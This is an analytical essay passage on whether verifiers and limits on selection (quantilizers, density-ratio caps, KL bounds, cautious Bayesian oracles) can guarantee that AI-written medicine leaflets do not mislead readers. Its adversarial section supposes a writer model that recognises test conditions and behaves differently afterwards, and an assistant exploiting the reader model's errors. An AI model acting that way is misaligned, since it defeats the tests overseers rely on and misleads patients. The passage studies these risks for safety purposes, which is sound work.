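Verifiers for complete text models have handled only small networks and small changes to the input. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) worked with classifiers of one to six layers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The verifier had to prove that the verdict would stay the same if one word changed slightly. For six layers, their most precise method took about 11 to 16 minutes per task on two graphics processors. A faster method took around ten seconds but often proved much less.

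"Slightly" here describes a change to the list of numbers that represents a word inside the network. The verifier covers every point within a certain distance of that list, including points that correspond to no word. A region large enough to contain the synonyms of "one" may also contain "two", and a leaflet with "one" changed to "two" should fail the check.

Competition benchmarks show a similar limit on size. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list one scored text benchmark, a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. The smallest click model that Jung and An fine-tuned is about 150,000 times larger. The competition's largest image network has 138 million parameters, so size is not the only obstacle. But the benchmark built to test verifiers on transformers uses two image models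 that its designers deliberately made shallow and narrow, with at most 76,000 parameters.

For large language models, researchers use a statistical method called randomized smoothing. Suppose a program makes many copies of a 100-word leaflet, hides 90 random words in each, and has a model classify the rest as clear or unclear. Suppose also that the model classifies 80% of the copies as clear. Changing any three words of the leaflet can affect only the copies that show at least one of them, about 27%. At least 53% will still be classified as clear, so the majority verdict can't change. The guarantee is probabilistic because the program estimates the 80% from a sample, and it covers the majority verdict, not the model's verdict on the full text.

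This kind of guarantee suits leaflets badly. Most copies with 90% of the words hidden would not show the dose, and a verdict that stays the same under any three word changes would also stay the same if "one tablet" were replaced with "ten tablets".

Guarantees like this can also fail in practice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested earlier smoothing methods on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. On one dataset, standard attacks changed the model's answer in more than 30% of the cases where a certificate had ruled this out. Their own method reduced these failures, in some cases to zero, but withstanding known attacks doesn't prove that a guarantee holds.

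For the leaflet company, scoring every leaflet that a small template can produce is therefore more practical than neural-network verification. It works with a large reader model, and the company can make sure that every approved phrase states the right dose.

### From the predicted response to the actual one

Suppose the company scores all 9.8 million leaflets and finds that U never exceeds 0.8%. It has proved a fact about the reader model. To draw a conclusion about people, it needs a second fact:

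V ≤ U + e

where e is the most by which the reader model underestimates the share of mistaken readers for any permitted leaflet. If e is 0.2 percentage points, the company has its guarantee. If e is 3 points, the proof allows up to 3.8% of readers to get the dose wrong. If nobody knows e, the proof sets no limit on V.

For example, one approved phrase might be "Take 2 tablets 1 time a day", which some people read as one tablet twice a day or two tablets twice a day. The training data contained no phrase like it, and the reader model predicts that 0.3% of readers will misread it, but 4% do. The proof about U is still valid. An assistant looking for the lowest U may put this phrase in every leaflet.

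Good average accuracy doesn't solve this, because e depends on the worst leaflet in the set, and the assistant can choose that one every time. A more powerful verifier doesn't help either. It could prove the limit on U for a larger set of leaflets, but the reader model has more chances to be wrong on a larger set.

### Whether anyone can model people well enough

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs work for fully specified systems of rules and symbols, and that the real world is rarely such a system. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Dickson also doubts that, even with complete rules, anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, similarly argues that some proposed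 proofs would need far more knowledge of biology than anyone has today.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied in the comments on Dickson's post that the laws of physics behind everyday experience are in fact known. Omohundro's main point was that engineers do not need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. The company can design its leaflet template this way, but not its readers. Knowing the laws of physics would not help with readers either, because every reader model described so far is based on observations of behaviour.

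Another commenter pointed out that a programmer can prove that a program behaves as intended, but that it is much harder to prove that its harmless-looking messages will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, because the proof would have to cover that server too. A leaflet is much like such a message, and nobody has the code for its readers.

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They propose replacing a single prediction with a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. The leaflet company might assume that any reader may stop after the first sentence, skip any paragraph or confuse any two adjacent numbers. It could then permit only leaflets that give the dose in the first sentence, with no other number nearby.

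This replaces an unknown prediction error with an assumption that people can inspect, which is an improvement. But the set has to include what real readers do. If the set leaves out readers who trust their memory of an older tablet, the proof does not cover them, and if it allows any reader to ignore the leaflet and guess, no leaflet will pass. The company would still need data from real readers to show that at most 1% behave in ways outside the set.

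Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the world model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a specification proved under it should hold with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 500 leaflets with an ε of 0.1% each, that probability is about 61%. But the bound ε has to hold for the leaflets the assistant selects, and selection can make errors far more common than among ordinary drafts.

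A third reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this would require accurate world models to be possible. This argument is weaker for persuasion than for physical plans. Li and Yin's network, for example, was accurate enough to shift people's decisions but far too inaccurate for a proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. For leaflets, the important assumption is the value of e.

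### Where the research stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple set up at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

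The programme has since moved away from that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed specialized AI systems, because general ones were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for that work went to tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

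Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has dropped a planned funding round for systems that combine software with physical processes and is instead spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. An earlier American programme is a good precedent, since software components verified in it withstood sustained attacks, even on a helicopter with people aboard.

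Ammann's long list of possible later applications includes power grids, medical devices and clinical trials, but nothing about how people respond to text. The closest entries are scientific models of uncertain systems, such as epidemics. For these, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check a model's consistency instead of its correctness. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. In the leaflet example, making proofs easier to produce would help limit U but would leave e unknown.

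## Which of the four failures a verifier could exclude

The leaflet company can get a guarantee without knowing the reader model's largest error by testing ordinary drafts on real readers and then limiting how far its selection departs from those drafts. The guarantee applies to the actual response V and holds however wrong the reader model is.

### From tested drafts to selected ones

Suppose that a failure is one person reading one leaflet and coming to believe a wrong dose. Let δ be the probability of a failure when a random reader gets a random draft from the base distribution. If selection makes no draft more than t times as likely as it was, each draft's contribution to the total grows at most t-fold, so

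probability of failure after selection ≤ t · δ

For best-of-n sampling, t equals n. If δ is 1 in 100,000, the company can pick the best of 100 drafts and at most 0.1% of readers will get the dose wrong, which is within its 1% limit.

Selection can do as much damage as this bound allows. For the medicine whose dose depends on age, weight and kidney function, two drafts in a thousand passed the reader model's check, and one of the two was confusing. An assistant that keeps writing until a draft passes makes each passing draft 500 times as likely. Multiplying 1/1,000 by 500 gives one half, which is exactly the share of released leaflets that were confusing. If the assistant stopped after 20 failed drafts and used a standard leaflet, it would release a confusing draft at most 2% of the time, but it would use the standard leaflet about 96% of the time.

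### Why a KL limit is weaker

Developers who use reinforcement learning usually limit KL divergence, not the density ratio. Let P be the probability of failure after optimization. Sorting all outcomes into failures and successes can only lower the KL divergence, so

KL ≥ P · ln(P/δ) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − δ))

The terms without δ, P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P), add up to at least −ln 2, and the term −(1 − P) ln(1 − δ) is never negative. Rearranging gives a bound found in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017):

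P ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/δ)

Beirami and colleagues' formula gives best-of-100 a KL of at most 3.6 nats. With δ at 1 in 100,000, that limit allows a failure rate of up to about 37%. A writer could reach this rate by failing 37% of the time and otherwise writing as before. At the 10 nats that OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached, the bound is 93%. To keep failures to 1% by limiting KL alone, OpenAI would have to stop at about 0.06 nats, which is less than the KL from choosing the better of two drafts.

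*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses the average density ratio over the texts that the optimized writer produces, which lies between these two measures. For best-of-n, this average is n²/(2n − 1), and the failure probability is at most the square root of (average density ratio × δ).

| What the company knows about its selection | Value for best-of-100 | Highest possible failure rate if δ is 1 in 100,000 |
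|---|---|---|
| Highest density ratio | 100 | 0.1% |
| Average density ratio | 50 | 2.2% |
| KL divergence | 3.6 nats | 37% |

A KL limit works better against text the base model would almost never write. The highest-scoring sequence that Kwa and colleagues found by search had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chatbot they used. A writer whose KL divergence from that chatbot is at most 3.6 nats could produce the sequence at most 0.3% of the time. A KL limit still allows failures that are merely uncommon, such as those with a probability of one in 100,000.

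### What it costs to establish δ

If responses are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in m responses is (1 − δ)ᵐ. For this to fall below 5%, the company needs

m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − δ), or about 3/δ

To certify a δ of 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, a verifier must collect about 300,000 responses with no failures. If three of the 300,000 readers got the dose wrong, the upper limit on δ would rise to 2.6 in 100,000, and the limit for best-of-100 would rise to 0.26%.

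Real readers may well fail more often than this. If 0.3% of them misread even the clearest draft, the bound for best-of-100 is 30%, which is useless. The company could instead count a draft as a failure only if more than 1% of readers misread it. But it takes about 300 readers, all answering correctly, to establish at 95% confidence that a single draft meets that standard. Testing 300,000 drafts would take about 90 million responses.

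The method therefore suits failures that are very rare among ordinary drafts. It is unnecessary for a single leaflet, because the company can test the final version on 300 fresh readers. If none of them gets the dose wrong, the true share of readers who would is below 1% with 95% confidence, however the assistant wrote the leaflet. If the company tests up to 20 candidates and releases the first to pass, it needs about 600 readers for each, because any of the 20 could be a bad leaflet that passes by chance. Limits on selection matter when an assistant writes too many texts to test each one, such as a different leaflet for every patient.

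### Quantilizers and capped writers

In 2015, MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, a form of limited optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of the base distribution, ranked by predicted score. The site that redraws until it gets a headline from the top 1% is an example. According to MIRI's summary, the expected harm is at most 1/f times that of the base distribution, which is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

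According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilizing also achieves the highest average predicted score for any given cap on the density ratio. If scores are normally distributed, a random pick from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while best-of-100, which has the same cap, averages 2.51.

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. Suppose some ordinary drafts do great hidden good and others do great hidden harm, so that the average effect is zero. Selection could keep only the harmful ones, and the resulting harm would exceed any multiple of that average. *When to use quantilization* concludes that in this case the only safe choice is to imitate the base distribution. A probability of failure avoids the problem because it cannot be negative.

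MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a patient gets two leaflets, and one random pair in 100,000 is contradictory. Choosing each leaflet as the best of 100 can multiply the probability of a contradiction by 100 × 100, to 10%. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions but assumes that costs are independent, which probably wouldn't hold for contradictions between leaflets.

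A developer can also cap a writer's output probabilities after training it with reinforcement learning. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) limits each text's probability to β times its probability under a safe base distribution, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Take the optimized writer that produced a garbled headline 1% of the time, when the base distribution produced it once in a billion draws. With β at 100, the capped writer would produce that headline about once in ten million draws.

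Estimating the failure rate for many values of β and taking the largest that looks safe favours values whose failure rates are underestimated, so the optimizer's curse also affects the safety estimate. Prinster and colleagues instead start with the strictest cap and loosen it step by step. They stop before the estimated failure rate, plus a worst-case allowance for the next text, exceeds the chosen limit. They prove that the average failure rate then stays within the limit, apart from a small term that depends on how much β would change if one observation were different. In practice, they have to approximate the weights in this calculation.

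They tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences for a simulated protein design task. Without a limit on the failure rate, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the constraints. With one, the failure rate followed the limit, and some moderate limits led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer attempts. But these limits allowed more than 60% of proposals to fail, so the experiment is no evidence that the method would be useful at a limit of 1%.

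### Regressional failure

A verifier can bound this failure but not remove it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the possible gain in a score grows with √KL if the score's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. The same inequality applies to prediction error. If the error averages zero on base texts and has normal-like tails of width s, then

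average error after optimization ≤ s · √(2 · KL)

In the headline example with an error of 0.3 percentage points, choosing the best of 100 could inflate the prediction by at most 0.8 points, and the actual inflation was about 0.5. Unlike the shrinkage formula, this bound doesn't assume that errors are independent of quality. It assumes that the errors have light tails for every text the writer could produce. No sample of texts can establish that, because a few very large errors may be too rare to appear in it.

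Huang and colleagues assume nothing about the shape of the tails, only that scores have a limited range and that the mean squared error on base texts is known. They prove that errors can lower the quality of best-of-n's choice by up to about √n times the typical error, ignoring constant factors. With a typical error of 1 point on a 100-point scale, best-of-100 could lose up to about 10 points. They also construct cases in which best-of-n does nearly this badly, so a low average error does not guarantee a good choice.

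Best-of-n goes wrong partly because a larger n gives the reader model's errors more weight, although it also makes a good text more likely to be among the candidates. Huang and colleagues separate these two effects with a method that draws as many candidates as the developer's compute allows but penalizes a high average density ratio. They prove that the method's guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows. In their tests on school mathematics, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not fall.

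### Extremal failure

Best-of-n and quantilizers cannot return a text that the base writer would never produce, and a cap limits how much more common rare texts become. This bounds extremal failure even if nobody knows what the reader model would get wrong. The main assumption is that the company tested drafts from the same writer it now uses. A new version of the language model has a new base distribution, so it needs new tests.

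The price is usefulness. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a limit of 1% on failures after selection.

| Cap on the density ratio | Highest average predicted score, in standard deviations above the base average | Failure rate allowed among ordinary drafts | Responses needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 2.67 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.37 | 0.001% | 300,000 |
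| 10,000 | 3.96 | 0.0001% | 3 million |

Each further step takes ten times as much testing and adds less to the score. The scores are predictions, so the real gains would be smaller.

Demski and Garrabrant worry that gradually loosening the cap would seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. They also ask where a trusted base distribution would come from.

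The other option is to refuse unfamiliar text, but a filter also selects drafts. If it accepts half of them, choosing the best of 100 accepted drafts can make a text 200 times as likely as it was before filtering. The company must either use the higher figure or measure δ only on drafts that pass the filter. If a program edits text directly, this increase has no finite cap, because the program can write things the base writer never would.

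### Sets of reader models

To release texts unlike any it has tested, the company would need a guarantee that doesn't depend on the density ratio. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes one based on caution. It compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the highest harm any member predicts is always at least as high as the correct prediction.

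In their method, a system gives each of many theories a prior probability and updates it as data arrive. The system keeps every theory that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. An action is acceptable only if none of the remaining theories predicts too much harm. If α is less than γ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − γ the system never drops the true theory. The resulting bound holds at every step and for every possible action, so it would cover heavily optimized texts too.

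Suppose the leaflet company starts with 1,000 equally probable theories of its readers and accepts a γ of 5%. It must then keep every theory that has at least about 1/20,000 of the combined probability. Suppose two theories differ only on the phrase "Take 2 tablets 1 time a day": one predicts that 0.3% of readers will misread it, and the other predicts 4%. Data on other phrases can't distinguish the two, so both stay in the set and the company must reject the phrase. If the true figure is 0.3%, the company would need data from about 330 readers of that phrase to rule out the 4% theory.

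Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a game with ten actions and 1,024 theories, where too high a reward caused an explosion. With a low α, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely exploded but earned little reward. With a high α, it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler rule that averaged the predictions of all the theories. So the system lost most of its usefulness when it kept the strong guarantee, even though the true theory was always one of the 1,024.

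This guarantee does not hold if the true theory is missing from the set. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the probabilities then settle on the theories closest to the truth for the observed data, which may not be close for other data. For example, every theory in the set might treat the earlier curve relating emphatic words to readers' response as a straight line. Enough data from ordinary texts would then make all plausible theories predict a response of about 8 at ten emphatic words per paragraph, where the true response is 0, and the prediction would look certain because the theories agree.

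Demski and Garrabrant list further problems in this situation: probabilities may be badly calibrated, estimates of averages may be arbitrarily wrong, and the system may not learn the right causal structure. They also doubt that any prior can account for the flaws of proposals optimized to score well under it.

A set of permitted reader behaviours, without probabilities, has the same weakness, but here a cap on selection can help. Suppose the company proves that a leaflet misleads at most 0.8% of readers who behave as the set allows, and finds that only 0.001% of readings of ordinary drafts involve any other behaviour. Choosing the best of 100 drafts can multiply that 0.001% by at most 100, to 0.1%, so the leaflet misleads at most 0.9% of readers in total, within the 1% limit. Combining the proof with the cap seems more promising than using either alone, because the company needs to describe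 only what nearly all readers do.

### Causal failure

All of these bounds assume that readers respond to a text in use as they did in the test. Suppose the company's records show no failures with long leaflets, but only hospital patients received them, and nurses explained the dose to those patients. At home, 2% of patients might get the dose wrong. No cap on selection would help, because the failure does not appear in the records.

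If the company gives random drafts to random patients, that problem disappears. A cap on the density ratio also satisfies Schweisthal and colleagues' overlap condition, because the company can choose only drafts that it might also have tested. Under these conditions, choosing whole drafts cannot cause a hidden causal failure beyond the t · δ bound. The bound does not apply if an editor adds a reassuring sentence to the winning draft, because the leaflet may no longer be one that the base writer would produce.

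Randomization also doesn't keep readers from changing. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Patients may similarly start to skim leaflets once all leaflets look alike. A proof therefore has to assume that readers don't change. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitoring the requests a system receives and recalibrating when they change.

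The measured response must also be the one that matters. For example, a certificate based on quiz answers does not establish what dose a patient takes at home.

### Adversarial failure

Even with a proof that U is at most 1% for every permitted leaflet, an adversary can still look for one with a low U and a high V.

The t · δ bound applies to V, but it gives no protection if an adversary can supply one of the drafts. Suppose a site picks the best of 100 headlines, one of which always comes from a contributor who knows an exploit. A randomly chosen headline then uses the exploit with probability 1/100. The bound still holds, but it equals 100 · 1/100 = 1, so it allows the exploit to win every time.

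An attacker could also tamper with the tests. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, about 30 of 300,000 responses will be failures. An attacker who deleted those 30 records could get the company to certify a rate ten times too low.

The hardest case is a writer that is itself the adversary. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a system might detect features unique to a test and behave differently elsewhere. Its test drafts would come from a different distribution than its later ones, and δ would be meaningless. It would help to use a simpler writer as the base, such as a fixed template or an older model the company has reason to trust. The stronger model could then choose among the simpler writer's drafts but not write its own. Its choices could still serve its own purposes, within the limit t · δ.

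### Harms outside the specification

A specification about V does not protect the reader's interest, W, as with the leaflet that omits the side effects. The company could add a limit for each such harm, but only if someone has thought of the harm and can measure it.

Limiting selection gives some protection even against harms nobody has listed. If one ordinary draft in 100,000 would frighten patients out of taking a medicine they need, the best of 100 will do so at most 0.1% of the time. Quantilizers have this advantage over a proof about U. But nobody knows how common a harm is among ordinary drafts without measuring it, and the bound is useless for a common harm. If 5% of a site's ordinary headlines mislead readers, the bound on how often the best of 20 will mislead them is 100%.

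### The verdict on each failure

| Failure | What a verifier could certify | Premises | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A limit on the average error after selection | Limited selection; a known typical error on ordinary texts, or light tails | The chosen text still falls short of its prediction, within the limit |
| Extremal | A limit on how much more common rare failures become | Enough real responses to drafts from the same writer; a cap on the density ratio or refusal of unfamiliar text | Rare failures still occur up to t times as often, and the company loses good but unusual texts |
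| Causal | The t · δ limit for choosing among whole drafts | Randomized tests, stable readers and the right measure of response | Readers change, or editors alter the chosen text |
| Adversarial | That no permitted text has a U above the limit | A correct proof; for any limit on V, also drafts and test data that no adversary controls | Texts that mislead real readers despite a low U |
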